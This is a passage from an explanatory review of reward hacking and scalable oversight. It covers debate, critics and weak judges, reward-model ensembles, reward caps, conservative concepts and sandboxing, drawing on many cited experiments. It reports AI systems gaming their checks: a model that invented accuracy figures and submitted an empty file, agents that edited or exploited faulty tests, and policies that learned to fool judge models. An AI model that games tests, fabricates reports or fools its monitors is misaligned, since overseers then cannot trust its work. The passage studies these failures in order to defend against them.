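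A penalty makes B's work easier. If a detected copy scores −91, the expected score for copying is

9(1 − q) − 91q = 9 − 100q,

which falls below 6 once q exceeds 3%. B then needs to read only 30,000 books. So an overseer does not have to catch every fault, just enough of them that faults do not pay. But when no amount of checking can reveal the fault, as in the cryptographic example, q is zero and no penalty helps.

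On this account, "more powerful" could mean only that the checker can use far more computation than the agent. Christiano thought a good evaluation might take too much computation to run every time, and expected a working system would have to learn from occasional scores.

For some tasks, the agent can supply the missing evidence. In an example from Arbital, A outputs part of a solved Sudoku, and B wants to reward only parts that belong to a complete solution. B may be good at Sudoku, but most of the solutions B finds will not match A's part. A can settle the matter by showing the rest of the grid, which B can check quickly. A commenter on the same page points out that in other cases a short proof can show only that an output is bad. Plagiarism seems to be one of these cases, because a matching book proves that a novel is a copy, but no short document proves that it matches no other book.

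### An action and a report

The program that copied a novel is well placed to identify the source. Christiano suggested training a system to output both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate the action. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the action is a story, and the report might list the works the story refers to or copies from. They wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even when it lowers the story's score.

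The two objectives conflict because the most informative report about a copied story is the one that makes the story lose its score. Suppose the overseer from the earlier example does not apply the penalty and adds 10 points for any report that appears complete.

| Story | Report | Story's score | Report's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lists no sources | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Copied | Names the source | 0 | 10 | 10 |
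| Copied, and the overseer does not notice | Lists no sources | 9 | 10 | 19 |

An overseer who misses the copying also misses the false report, so the bonus does not give the program more reward for honesty. If the overseer instead gives the bonus only to reports that reveal something, an original story earns 6 in total and a copied story with a confession earns 10. The program would then earn the most by copying a book so that it can confess. The comment on Arbital warns that, in general, if the same agent picks the action and earns reward for information about it, training favors actions that produce a lot of information.

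It is also unclear what a report should contain. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a secret message in the text, and Taylor and colleagues did not know what kind of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offense nobody had considered.

OpenAI tried a form of this idea in 2025. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the company trained models to write a "confession" after the main answer and rewarded honesty separately from the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehavior. Because the rewards are separate, an admission does not lower the answer's score, which removes the conflict in the table. But the confession alone also does not discourage copying during training. *Split Personality Training* goes further and puts the honest reporter in additional weights that are inactive while the main model answers, so training the reporter cannot change the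 main model's behavior. With both methods, developers still need some cases in which they can tell an honest report from a false one.

### A critic that is too strong

In its 2016 talk, MIRI asked whether the distinguisher in a generative adversarial network has to be smarter than the imitator and, if so, by how much. Taylor and colleagues point out that if the distinguisher understands grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. A more capable distinguisher can catch real failures. In an example from Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, the people being imitated always solve their Sudoku puzzles, so a distinguisher that can check a grid will recognize an imitator that cannot solve them.

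But a critic can also be too good at spotting imitations. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to make screwdrivers by producing objects that a critic cannot tell from the training examples. The system does not have the exact shades of paint used on those examples, so a critic that can measure color precisely will identify everything the system makes as an imitation. A useful screwdriver in slightly the wrong red will then score no better than a bent piece of metal, and the system will have no incentive to make the screwdriver.

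Christiano describes a similar problem with a tower of blocks. A person stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. A less skillful robot that works at the same speed always knocks it down. The robot should stack slowly, but the person never does, so the distinguisher could identify the robot by its slow stacking. Imitation training is more likely to produce fast failure, which at least resembles the person's own 1% of failures. As a possible remedy, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that the person do the task in a way that is easy to imitate. The distinguisher can help by showing the person which habits the robot fails to reproduce. This is demanding for the person, who may need to understand the robot's limitations rather well.

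The worry is less serious for the reward agent proposed in 2016, because a person labels its findings and can approve a slow tower or a screwdriver in a new color.

### Giving the overseer more information

A direct response to Christiano's problem is to show H how A produced its output. Christiano also hoped that an agent could exploit H's biases only while H did not know how the agent had chosen its action. An attention mechanism selects the parts of the input a network draws on, so if A used one to look at a particular painting, the designer can show H that painting. But a network may have memorized the painting in its weights during training, and then there is no single moment of copying to show. This kind of transparency does not work for a GAN's distinguisher, because seeing the imitator's computation would reveal which samples came from the imitator. Taylor and colleagues reviewed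 the methods then available for interpreting neural networks and thought them a good first step, though the methods did not yet deal with systems that could manipulate their supervisors.

Another response is to have AI help the overseer. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker argues that AI progress does not make people able to reliably evaluate harder tasks. Training on human feedback should therefore start to fail at some level of difficulty, unless AI systems help people evaluate the tasks.

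Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, is the best-known scheme of this kind. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who decides which is right. In the plagiarism example, a system that earned reward for exposing the novelist could search the library and show the judge one book. The judge would then need to compare two texts instead of a million. Irving and others supported the proposal with experiments in which the debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately.

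In debate, the critic must be capable enough to find the flaw, but the judge only has to recognize it once someone points it out. Researchers now often start from a weak judge, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls a judge weaker than both of its advisers "the common regime". The reward agent in the 2016 proposal has roughly the critic's role, and the person who labels its findings has the judge's.

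However, a critic is of little use if it misses the same errors as the policy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the errors of different language models are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable. It also reports that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for capability.

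### Judges larger than the policy

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a large judge resists a small policy, as it should if a general advantage in ability were enough. The policies were language models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters that solved school mathematics problems. A frozen judge saw each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and its verdict supplied the reward. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted during training. The table shows five of the twelve combinations.

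| Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6.3 times | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.5 times | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 7 billion | 14.9 times | 27% | 89% | 33%, 21% |
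| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.9 times | 22% | 54% | 61%, 61% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.39 times | 55% | 99% | 61%, 47% |

Even a judge 15 times the size of the policy came to accept nearly half of the wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave their total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with this reward, so the judges may not explain its lack of progress.

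Wang also asked whether the gap between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy fools the judge. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over its 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over its 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the gap determined the speed, the smaller judge should have taken longer to fool, but by the study's main measure its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. A judge's initial ability to separate right answers from wrong ones predicted how many wrong answers it eventually accepted better than the gap did. But twelve combinations of judge and policy are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and only one had a judge smaller than its policy. That judge accepted almost every wrong answer by the end, but so did a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge paired with the same policy.

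These judges were static, so the experiment does not test a reward agent that searches for its own errors. But it supports Christiano's point that an overseer more capable overall than the agent offers little protection if it lacks the specific knowledge needed to expose a wrong answer.

### Judges weaker than the system

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten games in eleven. It studied four games, and also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks the next. A weak overseer's chances depended heavily on the game. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for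 a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

*FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether language models could detect deception by AI agents of different sizes. Ordinary model judges became substantially less accurate as the agents grew, and asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help. In the paper's own method, a language model only extracts individual facts, and a solver program draws the logical conclusions. Its accuracy stayed above 90% for all agent sizes, and a judge with 7 billion parameters could use it to check agents with 72 billion. As in the Sudoku case, checking is easy once the relevant facts are available. The method would presumably help less with a judgment that nobody can express in logic, such as whether a novel is good.

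Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested weak judges with a strong critic more directly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers also ran the procedure without the critic for comparison. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which, unlike plain accuracy, gives little credit for always returning the same verdict.

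| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems the strong model solves | Problems the judge solves | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
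| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant. In the other three pairings, the critic's main effect was to reduce how often the judge endorsed wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points.

Elasky and colleagues found that a judge benefited from a critic only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at classifying answers, and the judges checked far less once they had a critique. The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain which judges benefited. In the first two rows of the table, the strong model led its judge by 8.5 and 8.7 points, yet only the first judge benefited.

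In these experiments, "more powerful" perhaps most precisely means better at spotting wrong answers, in a way the judge can verify and use. The evidence comes from only five pairings, on problems whose answers a program can check. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues did not train any model against the judges' verdicts, so the results do not show whether the benefit would last if a policy learned which wrong answers got past both the critic and the judge.

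## Making a learned reward harder to fool

A reward agent or an overseer acts as a second party that checks the policy. Amodei and colleagues also suggested three defenses that change only the reward function: making its learned parts resistant to adversarial examples, combining several rewards, and capping the reward. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learned concept that would exclude strange cases from the start.

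In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues drew on both agendas and proposed learned rewards as a general way to make agents do what users intend. They assumed that a model can learn those intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They acknowledged that the methods of the time were vulnerable to adversarial inputs and did poorly outside their training data, but did not think this contradicted the assumption.

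### Resisting adversarial examples

Amodei and colleagues named three ways to achieve what they called counterexample resistance: adversarial training, weight uncertainty, and architectural decisions, which they did not specify. Later researchers applied adversarial training to reward models, with the mixed results described above.

A neural network with weight uncertainty has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, so a developer can draw several sets of weights and compare the scores they produce. Suppose that a picture of a clean office scores 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 with three sets of weights, while a completely dark picture scores 2, 9 and 13. Both average 8, but the wide spread of the dark picture's scores suggests that the training data do not determine its score. The developer can then lower the dark picture's reward or ask a person about it.

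Taylor and colleagues pointed out that such a system becomes uncertain about the right cases only if it has the right variables. They recounted a parable in which the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network worked suspiciously well, and the researchers found that it had learned to detect brightness, because all the Soviet tanks in the pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds. A system with a variable for how much brightness matters could be unsure about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, but finding such variables and keeping track of their probabilities is difficult in practice.

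Even complete protection against adversarial examples would solve only part of the problem, because Amodei and colleagues regarded them as just one form of reward hacking. The robot that closes its eyes, for example, hacks its reward without using an adversarial example.

### Combining several rewards

A combination of rewards may be harder to hack than any one of them. Amodei and colleagues had two kinds of combination in mind: several physical implementations of the same formula, or several different proxies for the same informal goal. Two computers that apply one formula to the same camera picture protect against a fault in either computer, but both will reward the robot for closing its eyes. A camera, a measurement of the dirt in the robot's bin and an office worker's rating could disagree about it. (MIRI's objection to adding sensors still applies if the robot is capable enough to fool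 all three.)

The benefit depends on whether the rewards fail together. If each of three rewards is fooled by 1% of behaviors, independently of the others, the share that fools all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But suppose that 0.2% of behaviors fool all three for a shared reason, such as a bias in the data on which all three were trained. Then even the minimum of the three scores is wrong on at least 0.2% of behaviors, or 2,000 in a million, and adding a hundred more rewards with the same bias would not change this. A search over 1,000 random behaviors would find at least one of the shared errors 86% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the errors were independent.

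Amodei and colleagues mentioned averages, minimums and quantiles as ways to combine rewards, and warned that some bad behaviors might affect all the rewards together. The invented scores below show how the choice of method matters. The last column applies a rule that later researchers used, which subtracts a multiple of the variance (here 0.5) from the average.

| Behavior | Three scores | Average | Minimum | Median | Average − 0.5 × variance |
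|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the office | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Hiding the mess, which fools one reward | 14, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| Closing its eyes, which fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With the average, one large error is enough to make hiding the mess score higher than cleaning it up. The other three rules prevent this, but no rule helps when all three rewards make the same mistake. With the minimum, a good behavior gets a low overall score if even one reward wrongly scores it low.

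Three of these rules are more closely related than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the average, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula for a pessimistic reward,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the plausible values of the reward r. When β is very large, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as β approaches zero it gives the minimum. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the rule in the last column when β is 1. For cleaning, where the scores are close together, the full formula also gives 4.7. For hiding the mess it gives 2.4, while the shortened version gives −10, lower than any of the three scores. The variance rule can therefore be much harsher than the minimum when one score is far from the others.

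### The ensemble experiments of 2023

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' setting, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained five small reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. In some runs they also reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

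With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance produced no overoptimization in these runs, but simply averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Using the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With noisy labels, training on the average score increased the variance among the five models about 2.5 times, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues took this as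 a hint that the policy was exploiting whichever models overrated its answers.

They concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference data and varied the reward models more thoroughly. Developers make a reward model by pretraining a language model on a large body of general text and then fine-tuning it on preferences. The team pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

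The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs also performed better. On a summarization task, the summaries chosen by the largest of these ensembles beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for single reward models and 87.3% for an ensemble whose models differed only in fine-tuning, as they did in the experiment by Coste and colleagues.

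Even in the more varied ensembles, the members had errors in common. In one set of human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes in length.

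Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation that also applies to some forms of weight uncertainty. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimization tends to move the policy into these regions. The gold reward in the other experiment might not have revealed this problem, because a gold model that also overrated lists would have counted them as an improvement.

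### Errors that all the judges share

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no amount of comparison among the judges can reveal errors they all share. If every judge scores an answer 3 points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better and every judge were right. Disagreement therefore reveals only the errors that differ between judges, and averaging already reduces those.

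They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

In a test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56 between the judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

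The choice of rule made little difference in another of their tests. Five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The average of their scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%. The best single judge reached 7.5%, and a perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. The differences between the rules are well within the margin of error. Across all the judges, using five instead of one raised the figure by 2.8 percentage points. The answers came from a very small language model that solved only 3% of the problems, so the results might differ for a stronger one.

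*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling mitigates reward hacking, but assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs. Separate runs on the same data can still share an error, which averaging does not remove. This problem may be worse in ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one such design, in which several scoring components share a single network, and the experiments with pretraining suggest that these components would make similar mistakes.

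In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a policy learned to exploit four evaluators at once. It was trained on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, but fell sharply when training continued, even though the reward kept rising. Averaging the judgments of four language models from different developers made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy. The policy learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

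Evidence from outside the ensemble worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This agrees with the proof that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. However, trusted answers are much easier to get in mathematics than for a question such as whether an office is clean.

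*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every plausible reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. This covers many more possible errors than an ensemble of five models and doesn't rely on trained models making different mistakes, but the designer presumably has to estimate how strong the correlation is.

### Capping the reward

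A cap on the reward protects against strategies that rarely succeed but earn a very large reward when they do. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for cleaning but can instead try to trigger a software bug that awards a million points, and this succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Each try is worth 1,000 points on average, so the robot will stop cleaning. If the reward is capped at 10 points, each try is worth only 0.01 points on average.

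Amodei and colleagues noted that capping the reward does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes. Closing its eyes earns the robot the same reward as a perfectly clean office, so any cap that reduced one reward would also reduce the other.

They also warned that the designer may need to cap the total reward rather than the reward in each time step. For example, suppose a robot earns a point for each mess it cleans up, in an office that starts the day with ten messes. If the robot makes a new mess every minute and cleans it up, it can earn 480 points in eight hours without exceeding a cap of 1 point a minute. A cap of 10 points on the day's total removes the incentive to make more messes once the original ten are gone, but it also removes the reward for cleaning up an eleventh mess that somebody else made.

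A well-chosen cap on a learned reward can prevent much of the damage from rare errors. In the earlier invented case, ordinary candidates scored between 0 and 10, but one in 1,000 candidates was worthless and scored 20. A cap of 10 would hardly help, because flawed candidates would still score at least as high as all the others. A cap of 9 makes them tie with the best tenth of the ordinary candidates. If the developer then picks at random among the tied candidates, only about 1% of the winners in a large search are flawed, and the average true reward is about 9.4. Without the cap, the average was 0.1 in a search over 5,000 candidates.

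Much like a quantilizer, the cap works by giving up the search for the highest score. This works only if good candidates are far more common than flawed ones at the level of the cap, and if the designer knows roughly where that level is. If a policy can produce the flaw as easily as a good answer, it gains no extra reward from producing the good answer.

### Conservative concepts

A cap limits the reward for a strange object, but the reward function still counts the object as a success. Taylor and colleagues wanted the learned concept itself to exclude such objects. In the earlier example of a system trained on scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, they wanted the system to make "a pretty average screwdriver".

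The simplest concept that fits the examples might be any object with a handle and a narrow shaft, which includes the tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest concept that fits includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. A system that used the narrowest concept might report that it cannot make any screwdrivers, because it cannot reproduce any of the originals to the precision of the scan.

A conservative concept lies somewhere between these extremes. The designer could define it by requiring every measurable feature of a new screwdriver to fall within the range that covers 99% of the examples. This works well for length alone, but it rejects too many ordinary screwdrivers when there are many features. If the features vary independently, the share of ordinary screwdrivers that pass is 0.99 raised to the number of features, which is 90% for 10 features, 37% for 100, and about 0.004% for 1,000. The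 designer therefore has to choose which features matter.

Taylor and colleagues considered several existing methods:

- **Ordinary classifiers.** A system that makes whatever the classifier is most confident about will tend to produce edge cases. Adding these to the training data requires correct labels for weird objects, which people may find hard to judge, and further adversarial examples usually remain.
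- **Inverse reinforcement learning.** By default, it would also learn a simple separation between good and bad examples, and maximizing the resulting reward would lead to the same edge cases.
- **Generative adversarial networks.** The critic may recognize everything the system makes as an imitation, as with the screwdrivers in slightly the wrong paint.
- **Dimensionality reduction.** A model could compress each screwdriver to a few important features, and the system could then make new objects that match the examples only on those. This solves the paint problem, but the compressing model may itself have adversarial examples, which are strange objects that it treats as matching.

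They were more hopeful about anomaly detection, which identifies inputs unlike the training data, and thought it might make up for some of these weaknesses. They suggested combining it with dimensionality reduction and looking for where the combination fails. They were also unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural category or only a name for whatever people find reasonable in each case.

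### Asking about ambiguous cases

Under one definition suggested in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a conservative concept could consist of the cases that are unambiguously positive. This connects conservative concepts to the first topic on the paper's list, inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system notices an open question and asks a person. A tiny screwdriver would be ambiguous because the examples fit both "any object with a handle and a shaft" and "a hand-sized object with a handle and a shaft".

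In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the answer. If each hypothesis gives a definite answer, each answer from the person rules out at least one hypothesis. A learner that starts with 1,000 hypotheses therefore asks at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake, if one of the hypotheses is correct.

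Taylor and colleagues valued this guarantee because they wanted systems for which even one serious error might be unacceptable. Conformal prediction, which they also considered, does not offer it. A conformal predictor returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. But KWIK learning has severe limits too. Efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and a neural network has far too many possible settings to list. An extension that allows for no hypothesis being correct may need exponentially more labels as the number of dimensions grows.

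An ensemble of reward models can be seen as a rough approximation to KWIK learning, with five hypotheses in place of all the plausible ones. In the experiments with human preferences, none of the five penalized the policy's growing use of lists enough to stop it. The correct hypothesis was apparently missing, so agreement among the five did not mean what it means in KWIK learning.

### Whether uncertainty penalties amount to conservative concepts

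*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward when the reward models disagree with each other or when several simulated annotators do. This would help with the dark picture that scored 2, 9 and 13. But an unusual answer would keep its full reward if all the models and annotators overrated it by the same amount, so a penalty for disagreement alone does not make a reward model a conservative concept.

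Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, come closer by penalizing unusual answers directly. They consider it intractable to list every way of hacking a reward, which is also why MIRI could not simply add the missing negative examples. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The prediction should be accurate for answers like those in its training data and poor for strange ones, so the adjusted reward is

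learned reward − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is close to the combination of reduced features and anomaly detection that MIRI suggested, and it needs no examples of bad answers.

The table shows how often the method selected a correct answer from 512 candidates generated by a language model with 3 billion parameters. The small network had trained only on answers to the school mathematics problems.

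| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Mixed reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Learned reward with the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the school problems, the learned reward alone had reached 79.3% with fewer candidates before declining, so the penalty prevented most of the damage from a larger search. But on the other two sets of tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so part of the benefit came from relying less on a poor reward model.

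The method still differs from what MIRI wanted in several ways. "Typical" refers to the language model's own answers, good or bad, so a fault common in those answers receives little penalty. A large enough error in the learned reward can also outweigh the penalty. The small network may also have adversarial examples, as MIRI feared for dimensionality reduction. Yu and colleagues selected among answers from a fixed model, which is a much weaker search for such examples than training a policy against the adjusted reward.

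## Protecting the reward by engineering, isolation and blinding

Even a learned concept that excluded every strange case would have to run as a program on a computer. If an agent can change that program or overwrite its output, the quality of the concept no longer matters. The remaining six of the ten defenses in *Concrete Problems* try to keep an agent from accessing, changing or understanding its reward function.

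### Careful engineering

Amodei and colleagues begin their discussion of reward hacking with a buffer overflow, a common programming mistake. A program writes more data than fits in the memory reserved for it, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. In an invented example, the office robot's reward program has room for a list of 100 messes and stores the score directly after the list. A robot that reports a 101st mess overwrites its own score, perhaps with an enormous number. If this happens during training, the behavior is reinforced like any other way of earning reward.

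Amodei and colleagues expected such openings to multiply as systems grew more complex. If code contains on average one exploitable bug per 10,000 lines, scattered at random, a 1,000-line program has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a 100,000-line program almost certainly does. The number of strategies available to the agent also matters. As an extreme case, they mention that an agent could in principle execute arbitrary code from within Super Mario.

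"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that very careful engineering might prevent reward hacks that exploit software bugs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program follows a written specification on every possible input, while practical testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. This limits testing more than it would in ordinary software, because training can lead a policy straight to a bug that random tests would almost never hit. The paper suggests that other machine learning systems might help with both verification and testing. It also recommends a sandbox, which isolates the agent from its reward signal. For example, a computer in another building could calculate a robot's score and accept nothing from the robot except camera images.

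"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that careful engineering and isolation will not catch every bug. It suggests that a highly reliable "core" agent might ensure reasonable behavior from the rest of the system, but does not describe one. Developers can check 1,000 lines of code more thoroughly than 100,000, which favors a small core. But the core also has to recognize unreasonable behavior. A small program could stop a cleaning robot from touching the computer that holds its score, but to notice a mess hidden under a rug, the core would need to know a good deal about offices. It would then probably contain a large learned model that nobody can verify.

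### Mistakes in the program and mistakes in the rule

Engineering can remove flaws in the implementation of a reward, where the program fails to compute the rule that the designers wrote. The buffer overflow is a flaw of this kind, since the designers wrote no rule that gives a huge reward for the 101st mess. In a flaw of specification, the program computes the rule correctly, but the rule does not capture what the designers wanted. CoastRunners had a flaw of specification, so the boat would have kept circling in its lagoon even if its scoring code had been formally proven correct.

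Learned rewards make verification even harder. A proof needs a mathematical specification, and designers train a reward on examples because they can't write one. They might prove that the agent can't alter the reward model's weights, or that the score always lies between 0 and 10, but not that a high score means a clean office.

The boundary between the two kinds of flaw can shift, because engineering can fix a flaw in the specification whenever somebody can express the right rule in code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. The grading script checked only that a model file existed and that the report contained three numbers of the right type. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model, read the script, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. The script had worked as written, so the flaw lay in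 the specification, but an engineer could remove it by making the script load the model and recompute the numbers.

Protecting a test does not correct its errors, and Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built tasks where the tests were wrong. They took SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each repair, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks when one expected value was wrong and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other.

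Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests. But making the tests read-only didn't correct the faulty ones, so an agent could still write code that recognized a faulty test and gave the wrong answer it required.

*EvilGenie* (2025) also suggests that specification matters. It found far more reward hacking on programming problems with ambiguous instructions than on clear ones, for all the models tested. However, the comparison included only 9 ambiguous problems, against 145 clear ones.

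### Reward pretraining

Some reward functions are updated while the agent acts, and the agent can influence the updates. Suppose office workers rate a cleaning robot every week and the developers refit its reward function to the ratings. One week the robot happens to hand out biscuits, and its average rating rises from 7 to 9. The refitted function now rewards handing out biscuits, so the robot hands out more of them and cleans less.

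Reward pretraining breaks this loop. The developers fit the reward function in advance by supervised learning, then leave it fixed. The training data can be situations with known rewards or, as in inverse reinforcement learning, recorded behavior. If they fit the reward function to recordings of human cleaners, the robot cannot train it to reward biscuits.

Amodei and colleagues proposed pretraining the reward function as a defense against feedback loops and environmental embedding, where the agent tampers with the device that computes its reward. Pretraining seems better suited to feedback loops. The finished reward function is still stored in computer memory, and an agent that can write to that memory can replace it, so pretraining also needs a sandbox. Nor does pretraining stop a robot from closing its eyes, which changes the input to the reward function but leaves the function alone.

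*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a pretrained reward cannot learn anything further, which "may create other vulnerabilities". Such a reward is the kind of "static object" that the paper's proposal for an adversarial reward function was meant to replace. Later experiments with frozen rewards support the concern, since policies found errors that nobody corrected. If the reward is updated instead, any channel through which it learns about new hacks may also let the agent influence it.

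Developers can compromise by updating the reward in rounds, as in the loop for an adversarial reward function, using labels from people who see the robot only in recordings. The robot has no direct contact with these people, so it can affect their labels only through what the recordings show. Longer rounds give the policy more time to exploit errors in the current reward, while shorter rounds require more labels and give the policy more chances to discover what looks good on a recording.

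### Removing the gain from tampering

Two of the proposals leave the agent able to tamper with its reward but try to make tampering worthless to it.

Model lookahead is for agents that plan by using a model of the world to predict where a sequence of actions will lead. Developers can base the reward on the states such an agent anticipates instead of its present state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a reward function can penalize an agent for planning to replace it, although it no longer controls the agent after the replacement. They compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but does not want to become an addict.

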